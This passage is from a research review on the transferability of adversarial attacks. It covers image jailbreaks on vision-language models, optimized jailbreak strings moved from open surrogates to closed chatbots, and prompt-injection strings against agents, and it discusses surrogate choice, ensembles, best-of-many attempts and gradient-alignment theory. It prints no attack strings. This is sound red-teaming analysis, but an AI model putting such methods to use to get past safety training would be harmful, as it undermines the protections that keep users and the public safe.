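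This result seems at odds with their own measurements. They found that no two models had similar activations just after the connector, where the attack succeeded, although models built on the same language model had very similar activations by its final layer. Different connectors may send the same picture to different places in the space, while related language models respond similarly to any given place. That would explain why vectors transfer and pixels don't, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it. Someone attacking a closed model cannot insert vectors and would have to find a picture that produces them.

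### Pixels are shared data too

Images that change a description are hard to account for with this explanation. Like image jailbreaks, they reach the model as pixels and pass through whatever connects the encoder to the language model, yet the best of these attacks usually succeed against commercial models. If images behaved like changes to activations, these attacks should also fail.

The two-network proof alone doesn't explain why image jailbreaks transfer less, because an image jailbreak is formally a data-space attack, and every vision-language model accepts pixels. If two of these models computed exactly the same function of image and text, the first half of the proof would guarantee that image jailbreaks transfer perfectly between them. The failures between open models therefore mean that the models process those particular pixels differently.

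Other work suggests that shared inputs are not enough for transfer, and that internal geometry can matter for data-space attacks too. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a proof that rotating a model's features leaves the best attack direction at the input unchanged, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues. But in the paper's experiments with toy models, input attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the training data gave the models a similar arrangement of features, 33% when the similarity was weaker, and 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

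Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which the successful image attacks differ from Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks: some carry readable meaning, some provoke generally toxic output without making the model obey a request, and some aim at a single output, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work with any request. They leave open which of these differences matters.

### Do encoders share the features that matter?

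A description attack moves an image's embedding towards that of a real photograph, such as one of a cake. Encoders trained on large collections of pictures all learn what a cake looks like, and developers train vision-language models to put that information into words. A perturbation that makes several encoders detect a cake therefore uses a signal that the rest of the model is already trained to handle. An image jailbreak needs a signal that means "comply with the next request", which ordinary photographs don't contain. The optimizer has to create one, and may produce a pattern that only the surrogate responds to.

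This account explains both results, but it remains an inference. Researchers have measured how well description attacks transfer between different encoders, though not whether shared meaning is the reason. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues ran a description attack on the Prismatic models. It would be informative to craft both kinds of image on the same surrogate and test them on the near-copy with the separately trained connector. If the false description transferred and the jailbreak did not, that would show that the connector does not block all adversarial images.

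Hand-designed images offer some indirect support. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got past the safety training of six frontier models with pictures whose harmful meaning a person could work out. One type succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text attack. They used no surrogate model, so this is not evidence of transfer in the classical sense, but it does show that images a closed model can interpret can affect whether it complies.

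### How much does the connector explain?

The claim with the best experimental support is that images take a model-specific path into the language model. That support comes from the two results on connectors, both from open models that join separately trained parts. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest frontier models instead use early fusion, meaning developers train them on images and text together. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) also found poor transfer of image jailbreaks between some early-fusion models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that those models also represent images too differently for the jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not test this themselves.

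The connector could be only part of the explanation, because false descriptions have to pass through it too. Training forces every connector to handle the embeddings of ordinary pictures sensibly, so connectors may treat those embeddings similarly but differ on the unusual ones that a jailbreak produces. The usual attack methods would add to the difference in transfer. Most description attacks are optimized using only encoders, so they can't be fitted to a surrogate's connector or language model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their jailbreaks through the whole system. This explanation is also an inference.

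Gupta and colleagues expect that representation-space attacks might begin to transfer widely if different models' representations grow more alike with scale, as some researchers argue. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on a strong version of the claim that representations converge. They find that no linear map aligns existing vision representations with language representations, and they argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. Their evidence bears on transfer only indirectly, since two models could share this mismatch and still respond alike to an adversarial image.

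### Is jailbreaking simply a harder objective?

Getting a model to comply with any harmful request looks harder than getting it to mention a cake. Safety training, the obvious reason, doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer whether or not the language model had safety training, and jailbreaking the surrogate took a similar number of steps in both cases.

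The attacker's optimization objective does seem to matter. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized for the exact wording of prepared answers, and suggested that tighter constraints or better optimization might improve transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* with an attack called UltraBreak. It rewards replies close in meaning to the desired one, keeps the image smooth, and makes it remain effective when moved, rotated or resized. They crafted one image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and paired it with a text instruction that encourages compliance.

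This is the clearest counterexample so far to the idea that image jailbreaks don't transfer between open models. The table gives success rates on SafeBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. The last two columns are averages over four open targets.

| Version of UltraBreak | Surrogate, SafeBench | Other models, SafeBench | Other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text instruction without the image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
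| No constraints on the image | 89.8% | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Reward for exact wording | 72.4% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
| Full attack | 81.6% | 71.8% | 57.6% |

Of the three images, the unconstrained one performed best on the surrogate and worst on other models, a pattern consistent with overfitting. Loosening the objective added about 16 to 17 points on the other models. The attack is universal and still transferred, so universality alone doesn't prevent transfer.

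The scores come from a HarmBench classifier, and Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected one because it often disagreed with their own judgements. However, Cui and colleagues got broadly similar results on AdvBench with a second scoring method.

Plots of the surrogate's loss were much smoother with UltraBreak's looser objective, and Cui and colleagues argue that this helped the attack transfer. The classical theory also predicts better transfer from smoother surrogates, though here the smoothness came from the attacker's choice of loss and not from the model. UltraBreak's constraints also produced images with shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models recognize such shapes because they have learned to read text in pictures. That would make UltraBreak another case of shared features, but they base this on looking at the images.

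The experiment weakens the argument that image jailbreaks transfer less because there are so many possible images. Description attacks with a budget of 16/255 transfer, even though they can use about 33 values for each colour channel of each pixel, which allows over 10<sup>200,000</sup> images at 224 by 224 pixels. The size of the search space matters less than whether the objective and constraints steer the search towards something other models recognize.

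### Results on closed models

Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak on five closed models, again with Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate.

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

On the first three, all small models, the average success rate rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. The percentages seem to be out of about 50 requests, so the gain on each model is five to seven extra successes. Cui and colleagues do not report testing the text instruction alone on closed models. On one open model, LLaVA-1.6, that instruction raised the AdvBench success rate from 21% to 91% without any image, so some of the gain on the closed models may come from the text.

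On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five, there was no convincing gain. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and the surrogate. In their tests on open models, attacks built on a 7-billion-parameter surrogate generally transferred better than those built on a 2-billion-parameter one, but they lacked the computing power to test a surrogate near frontier scale. Like the earlier comparisons by size, this one doesn't test the classical preference for simple surrogates.

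Optimized images have also worked against more recent models, but the attack used the target's responses. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that their images beat an attack that displays the harmful request as text in a picture by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To adapt images to a new target, they train two small classifiers on its responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer, the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, and both guide the optimization. Because the attacker has to query the target before crafting the final image, the gains do not show that an image crafted only on open models would work.

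## Which surrogates work for optimized jailbreak strings

Image jailbreaks crafted on open models have barely affected the strongest closed ones. Optimized text transferred earlier and more successfully. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimized jailbreak strings on open chatbots, then added the same strings to harmful requests sent to commercial models. To their knowledge, they were the first to show automatically generated jailbreaks transferring reliably across many language models.

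### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

The surrogates were two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, which are open chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA. Zou and colleagues made two strings on the Vicuna models alone, using different random seeds, and a third on all four models. They optimized each string on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 388 others.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
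|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any one of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

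The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the model made a reasonable effort to do what the request asked, which sometimes took human judgement. The GPT and Claude models gave one deterministic reply each. For PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, the researchers sampled eight replies and counted a success if any complied, so its column is not directly comparable with the others. Some figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in the table, including GPT-4's, which is 53.6% in the text and 46.9% in the table.

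Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. As with CLIP encoders for images, no set of surrogates was best against every target. However, each of these results comes from one or two strings, and a string that happened to transfer well could produce the same pattern.

In the run with four surrogates, success on closed models rose during the first half of the optimization and then started to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. Zou and colleagues suspect overfitting to the surrogates, which also seems to limit how well some image attacks transfer.

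### Did Vicuna work because it imitates ChatGPT?

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suggest that this made it an unusually good surrogate for GPT models, since it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5 (a model trained to imitate it). They note that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. The conjecture also fits the classical theory, because a good imitation might have input gradients that point in similar directions to the original's. But imitating the target's classifications brought little benefit in Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors.

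The 2023 table offers limited support. Strings optimized on Vicuna worked about as often on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, even though Vicuna imitates only GPT-3.5, but PaLM-2's rate was helped by allowing eight tries. Compared with sending the request alone, the strings raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4, and only the Claude models resisted them.

Zou and colleagues wanted surrogates distilled from Claude and GPT-4, and they started with LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Strings optimized on these surrogates had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models. Training on a commercial model's replies may therefore produce a good surrogate in general. But the narrower conjecture is that such a surrogate works best against the model it imitates, and an average over several targets can't test that.

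*Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence against optimized strings, includes a better comparison, which covers several surrogates and targets and is based on 100 harmful requests. The attack was a later variant of the 2023 method, designed to transfer better, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows success rates for strings made on three undefended surrogates.

| Target | Qwen-2.5-7B strings | Llama-3-8B strings | Vicuna-13B strings |
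|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| Average of four open models | 10% | 21% | 16% |

Vicuna was the worst of the three surrogates against GPT-3.5, the model it is supposed to resemble, although its strings beat Qwen's on the open models. Vicuna strings had only one, two and three successes on the closed models. That is too few to support even a weaker form of the conjecture, although Qwen strings did far better on Gemini than on the GPT models and Vicuna strings did not.

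GPT-3.5 also seems to be easy to attack whatever the surrogate. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) used strings from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but none from Vicuna. With up to 100 tries per request, the attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. A high success rate on GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate resembles it.

### Transfer between 13 open models

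In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether a string made on one model would work on most others, as many had expected from the word "universal" in the title of the 2023 paper. They used 13 open models so that they knew exactly what they were attacking.

Six of the models, two versions each of Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling, had received safety training by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven, which included Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had not.

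Meade and colleagues repeated the attack with three of the original surrogate sets: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three strings per set, spending up to 24 hours on each. They measured the change in success rate, which is the share of requests that received a harmful reply with the string minus the share without it, and used Llama-Guard, an open model trained to detect harmful content, to judge the replies. They set negative changes to zero, which makes the strings look slightly more effective, and they measured transfer on the same 25 requests used for optimization, which should also favour the attacker.

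Transfer was still inconsistent. Strings from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and strings from the Vicuna-only sets had some effect on Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5 was resistant even though it was not preference-optimized. The average change was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one Starling model.

They then used the preference-optimized models as surrogates, singly and in pairs from the same family. None of these nine sets produced strings that transferred consistently. Strings made on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the other. Zou and colleagues had found that strings made on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, so using a surrogate from the target's family helps for some families but not others.

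Part of the explanation is that the attack often failed on the surrogate itself. Three strings optimized on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three strings optimized on both Llama 2 models, two produced no harmful replies from either. A string that doesn't work on its surrogate has little success to transfer, so these results are better evidence that Llama 2 is hard to attack than that it is a poor surrogate. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that many of their strings had not converged after 24 hours.

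*AnchorRep* (2026) later found the same contrast. Direct optimization of a separate string for each request succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 77% of requests to Mistral.

### Models that refuse but do not resist

Some developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on example replies alone, without preference comparisons. Meade and colleagues tested five such models. Vicuna and Koala already existed, and they trained the other three from the base version of Llama-2-7B:

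- DistilLlama2 learned from the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat;
- Saferpaca learned from general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples;
- SelfAlign learned from replies that a base model had written with the help of a few human guidelines.

These three models looked safe when requests had no jailbreak string. Averaged over five collections of unsafe requests, DistilLlama2 gave harmful replies to 0.2% and Saferpaca to 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for the newer Starling model. With strings optimized on them, all three gave many more harmful replies than the preference-optimized models did, and after far fewer optimization steps. The strings also worked on new requests, including ones on topics they had not been optimized on, such as hate speech.

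Transferred strings followed the same general pattern. Meade and colleagues made 63 strings on 21 sets of surrogates and, for each target, looked at the set whose strings transferred best. Even those strings had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or the newer Starling model, but several fine-tuned models, such as Koala and Saferpaca, were vulnerable. A low rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests therefore doesn't predict resistance to transferred strings.

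DistilLlama2 also bears on the conjecture about Vicuna, though Meade and colleagues don't make this connection. It was one of the 21 sets of surrogates, and it was trained to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat, starting from the same base model. If training on a target's replies were enough to make a good surrogate, DistilLlama2's strings should have worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but almost no transferred string did. This is a hard test because many strings optimized directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat also fail against it. A controlled distillation experiment would need a target that is easier to jailbreak.

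### Resistant surrogates and mixed surrogates

*Snare* is more favourable to surrogates with strong safety training. Its transfer-oriented attack succeeded directly on 38% of requests to Llama-3-8B, compared with 81% for Vicuna-13B and 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Yet strings made on Llama-3-8B transferred best on average, to both open and closed targets. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for one pair of models. Strings from Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen strings did on Llama 3.2.

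This resembles the classical finding that a network hardened against attack can be the better surrogate, but the evidence here is thinner. The asymmetry comes from one pair of models and may only mean that Qwen is the easier target. *Snare* compares just three surrogates, which differ in much besides safety training. A resistant surrogate may help only an attacker whose method can overcome its resistance, which would reconcile these results with those of Meade and colleagues. This is a guess that could be tested by running both attacks on the same surrogates.

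Mixing surrogates with different tokenizers has also helped. The original method could directly combine gradients only from models that shared a tokenizer. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids this restriction by not using gradients. With Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen as surrogates, its strings succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 51.2% of those to Gemini Pro. Adding surrogates with other tokenizers, such as Llama 3, raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would mean the gain on GPT-4 was four requests.

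Rajput and Subramanyam report a larger effect on GPT-4o. They compared their system with AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier one that also learns to generate new strings from a collection of successful ones. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% of requests when trained on strings from Llama-2-13B alone, and on 22% when strings from Vicuna and Guanaco were added. Their own system, trained on strings from three other model families, reached 45%. They attribute this result to the mixture of families, but about three quarters of their strings came from one surrogate, and their generator also works differently. The rise from 1% to 22% is better evidence that the choice of surrogates matters, because the system stayed the same.

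### Why results on closed models are hard to interpret

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put both results in an appendix because OpenAI could have patched the models or added filters without outsiders knowing.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their attack before publishing it, and predicted that their examples would probably stop working. So when a later study finds little transfer to GPT-4, the surrogate may be poor, or OpenAI may have trained the model to resist such strings.

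Zou and colleagues also suspected that Claude's chat interface screened requests before the model saw them, while the API did not. Tests on open models show that filters can greatly reduce an attack's success. In *Snare*, the original attack succeeded on 71% of requests to an undefended Vicuna-13B, on 9% with a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, and on none when WildGuard, an open classifier, screened the requests. To an outsider, the filtered Vicuna would have looked as robust as Claude 2.

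The text filter was far less reliable against the transfer-oriented attack, cutting success from 81% to 1% on Vicuna but only from 89% to 83% on Qwen. A hidden filter could therefore make one surrogate seem better than another because its strings read more naturally, even if the model behind the filter is equally vulnerable to both sets of strings.

#### Judging the replies

Meade and colleagues describe the scoring in the 2023 paper as a search for set phrases that signal a refusal. The list they reproduce includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "illegal" and "unethical". A successful attack can therefore be scored as a refusal if the harmful reply mentions that the activity is illegal.

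It can also pass a harmless reply. In an example from Meade and colleagues, a Starling model received a request for shoplifting advice with a jailbreak string added. The model began its reply with "Sure" but then offered tips on how to *avoid* theft.

Phrase matching seems to overcount successful jailbreaks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging a reply by its opening words consistently gave higher success rates than asking GPT-4o to judge its meaning. This also affects the replication by Meade and colleagues, who used phrase matching to reproduce the GPT-3.5 result.

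Better automatic judges still pass weak replies. Rajput and Subramanyam compared their own system with AmpleGCG-Plus on Mistral-7B, where both had a 100% success rate. They asked four researchers to rate 40 replies that a safety classifier had already marked as successful, half from each system. On a five-point scale for relevance to the request, replies to AmpleGCG-Plus strings averaged 3.62 and replies to Rajput and Subramanyam's strings averaged 4.62. They report that many of the AmpleGCG-Plus successes engaged only loosely with the request or gave little usable detail.

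#### Counting the best of several strings

Optimization gives very different results from one run to the next, so the best string's success rate overstates what an attacker can expect from a single run. While checking their code, Meade and colleagues optimized three strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested each on new requests to the same model. The best string succeeded 59.7% of the time, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for their string. On Vicuna-7B, the best string succeeded 93.3% of the time and the average was 75.8%.

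A more generous rule counts a request as jailbroken if any string in a set works on it. The last row of the 2023 table allows four strings. Rajput and Subramanyam allow 100, and they report how success on Llama-2-13B depends on that number:

| Strings tried per request | Measured success | Expected if each string had an independent 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
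| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates are close to what repeated attempts would produce if each had a 5% chance of success. The 96% rate is therefore due much more to repeated attempts than to the strength of any one string.

The same calculation is harder for GPT-4o because only the result for 100 strings is available. If all requests were equally difficult, each string would need to work just 0.6% of the time to produce the published 45% success rate. If some requests were easy and the rest impossible, the average string could work far more often and still produce the same rate.

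Sending many strings to the target and keeping whichever works is a simple query-based attack. Its success depends partly on the surrogates that produced the strings and partly on the number of tries. An attacker who can send 100 messages may not care how much each contributes, but it matters when comparing surrogates, so only studies with the same number of tries are comparable.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

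*TAO-Attack* (2026) comes close to a clean test of transfer, though its closed models are no longer current. It used each of three methods to make one string on Vicuna-7B, then sent each string to four closed models. A reply counted as a success only if it passed a phrase check, a GPT-4 judge and, finally, human review.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
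|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 2023 method | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG, an improved version | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The surrogate is the same in every case, so the rise from 30% to 82% on GPT-3.5 comes from the method or from luck with a single string. On the newer models, the best method gained little. The figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 requests, so 4% would be two successes. The test set also included the 25 requests used for optimization, which makes the low rates more surprising.

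In 2023, the original method had a 34.5% success rate on GPT-4, using Vicuna surrogates and the better of two strings, compared with 0% on GPT-4 Turbo here. The two studies used different targets, surrogates, requests and judging methods, so better safety training alone may not explain the drop.

Transfer succeeded more often in other tests. In *Snare*, strings from Llama-3-8B succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 17.0% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5 for transferred strings, higher than the 9.0% for Llama 2. It takes this as a sign that many models share weaknesses. Some of those successes may not have needed a string, since GPT-4 complied with 8% of plain requests in the 2023 study.

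*SlotGCG* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that its strings succeed at least as often as the original strings. It made them on Vicuna-7B and tested them with the 388 test requests from 2023 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only GPT-3.5 was among the original targets, so for the other three, the success rates being compared come from different models.

None of these studies tests a fixed jailbreak string from an open surrogate on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any newer model. So they can't show how well such strings transfer to the closed models of late 2026 when the attacker gets no feedback from the target.

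The nearest evidence is on prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings optimized on a surrogate, Qwen3-4B, against seven other models without further optimization. It kept only cases where the attack had worked on the surrogate, so a failure on a target model can't be explained by a string that never worked. It tested both strings made for a single task and universal strings meant to work across tasks.

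| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The strings still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the surrogate, but hardly at all on the GPT and Claude models. Being in the same family as the surrogate mattered much more than being close to it in size. This supports the classical finding about families, although the Llama 2 results show that the finding doesn't hold for every family. The finding is also of little use to an outsider attacking GPT-5 or Claude, unless the developer has released an open model similar enough to serve as a surrogate.

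## Gradient alignment and representation similarity as predictors

An attacker who has no open-weight model related to the target needs another way to judge whether a surrogate resembles it. Gradient alignment has the best theoretical support, but computing it requires the gradients of both models, and the operator of a closed model does not reveal that model's gradients. Researchers have therefore measured gradient alignment between open models or used a different similarity measure.

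### Measuring gradient alignment from outside

If a service returns confidence scores, an outsider can estimate the product $RS$ for an image with two queries, because moving the image a short distance $h$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about $h \cdot R \cdot S$. The product is enough to rank surrogates against that target. Separating $R$ from $S$ takes far more queries, over 150,000 if the outsider changes the values of a 224 by 224 colour image one at a time.

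The two-query test is a small version of the attack, so it measures transfer instead of predicting it. It doesn't help with a service that returns only labels or text, and preprocessing may erase a very small step.

Text is harder to attack with gradients because a language model converts each token into a vector from a fixed list, and a small step along the gradient usually lands between the listed vectors, where there is no token. Suppose the current token is at (0, 0), the gradient points to the right, and the nearest replacement is at (3, 4). Instead of moving slightly to the right, the attacker has to jump 5 units, mostly upwards. The gradient predicts the effect of that jump only if the slope of the loss stays the same all the way.

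$R$ is undefined for models with different tokenizers. Even models that share a tokenizer learn their own token vectors, so their gradients are not directly comparable. Researchers could instead use each model's gradients to estimate the effect of every possible token swap, then compare the estimates. Published measurements of this kind are hard to find, so the evidence on gradient alignment comes from images.

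### Nearly orthogonal gradients in ImageNet networks

Demontis and colleagues cite *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) for the observation that gradients align between models when attacks transfer, but that paper reports almost the opposite. It compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine similarity between two networks' input gradients was 0.01 to 0.04, and the paper describes the gradients as almost orthogonal. The networks' decision boundaries, the borders between one label and the next, did line up.

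Attacks still transferred. Liu and colleagues took a single step along the surrogate's gradient, the same perturbation as in the classical derivation, and the other networks misclassified 75% to 93% of the resulting images. A multi-step attack did about as well. The table shows results for two of the five targets.

| Target | Surrogate | Average cosine | Misclassified, single step | Misclassified, many steps |
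|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 81% | 81% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 75% | 77% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 0.02 | 80% | 78% |
| ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 75% | 61% |
| GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | 0.02 | 93% | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 0.01 | 88% | 89% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | 0.01 | 87% | 88% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 86% | 82% |

The cosines are small, but they rank the surrogates fairly well for the attack with many steps. GoogLeNet has the lowest cosine with ResNet-152 and is the worst surrogate against it. VGG-16 has the highest cosine with GoogLeNet and is the best surrogate against that model. Against VGG-16, all four surrogates have a cosine of 0.02 and fooled it on 79% to 81% of images. With 100 images and cosines rounded to two decimals, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it matches the theory's prediction for a fixed target.

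The cosine predicts transfer less well when the targets differ. It is the same in both directions between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, but images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time. This is consistent with the theory, since the two targets can have different values of $S$.

A cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 is also further above chance than it looks. Two random directions in a space with 150,528 coordinates have a cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value. Real gradients vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, which raises the chance level, but the measured alignment is probably not all due to chance.

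### How attacks transfer despite low alignment

The size of the perturbation partly explains this. Liu and colleagues allowed a root mean square change of about 23 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, shifting every pixel by 8 gives a value of 8. They also tried much smaller perturbations, of about 1.2 to 1.6, which fooled the surrogate every time but fooled other networks on at most 16% of images, and often on fewer than 10%. So with small perturbations, nearly orthogonal gradients did go with poor transfer.

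A rough calculation shows how much perturbation size alone could compensate for poor gradient alignment. The larger perturbation is about 18 times the smaller one. If the loss rose linearly, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.04 would keep 4% of the effect, so the larger perturbation would have 72% of the effect that was enough to fool the surrogate. That might also be enough to fool the target, since the small perturbation may have been larger than necessary. With a cosine of 0.01, the same calculation gives 18%, which makes GoogLeNet's success as a surrogate harder to explain.

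The curvature of the loss probably explains the rest. Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the labels that five networks gave it. The regions with the correct label had similar outlines in all five networks, and all were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. Moving the image *against* the gradient, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct label, also led to a mistake sooner than moving it in the random direction. All the networks were therefore fragile along the line of the gradient, even though the slope at the starting point was a poor guide to their behavior further along. This single image illustrates the idea but doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

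Two models' gradients can also share a useful component when the cosine between them is close to zero. If each gradient is the sum of a shared component and a private one five times as long, with all the components at right angles, the cosine between the two gradients is 1/26, or about 0.04. Yet a step along the surrogate's gradient still moves about 20% of its length in the shared direction. If the private components change quickly from point to point and the shared one doesn't, the shared component will matter more over longer distances.

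The same picture suggests why ensembles help. Averaging four such gradients cancels much of their private components, which raises the share of each step that goes in the shared direction to 37%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, images crafted on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with a smaller perturbation than the single surrogates used. For targeted attacks, the fifth network gave the chosen label on 11% to 46% of images, compared with at most 4% for a single surrogate, although the ensemble's perturbations were larger for these attacks.

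They also tried the closed service Clarifai, whose training data and labels they didn't know. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the real content, and 2% received labels close in meaning to the target label. For images made on an ensemble of four models, the figures were 76% and 18%. They judged the labels subjectively. Nobody outside Clarifai could check its gradients, but images made on the surrogates fooled it even though the surrogates' gradients were nearly orthogonal to one another.

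### Adding smoothness to the theory

Later theory no longer treats gradient similarity as a sufficient explanation of transfer. *TRS* (2021) illustrates why with two decision boundaries that zigzag along the same path, with their segments at right angles to each other. Their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere, but the boundaries are so close together that almost any perturbation that crosses one also crosses the other. A smooth model can't zigzag like this, so orthogonal gradients limit transfer only if the models are also smooth.

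For a targeted attack from model $F$ to model $G$, *TRS* gives a lower bound on the probability that an image transfers:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of attacks that fail on the surrogate, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on ordinary images. $R_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient alignment over all possible inputs and labels. Both $c_F$ and $c_G$ compare the loss before and after the attack, relative to the size of the gradient. $c_F$ is the largest value over all inputs when a curvature allowance of $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ is added to the change in loss, and $c_G$ is the smallest value when the allowance is subtracted.

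Only the last term compares the two gradients, and it shrinks as they align. Less smooth models have a larger $\beta$, which weakens the bound, so alignment guarantees less transfer. A companion upper bound shows that attacks must transfer poorly between smooth models with orthogonal gradients.

The lower bound is more useful for its direction than for its numerical values. If the surrogate and target are the same model, $R_{\min}$ is 1 and every successful attack transfers. But $c_F$ is then at least as large as $c_G$, so the right-hand side is zero or less whenever $c_G+\epsilon$ is positive, and the bound guarantees nothing even in this easiest case. $R_{\min}$ is also a worst case over every possible image, so a researcher can't calculate it from a sample of 100 photographs.

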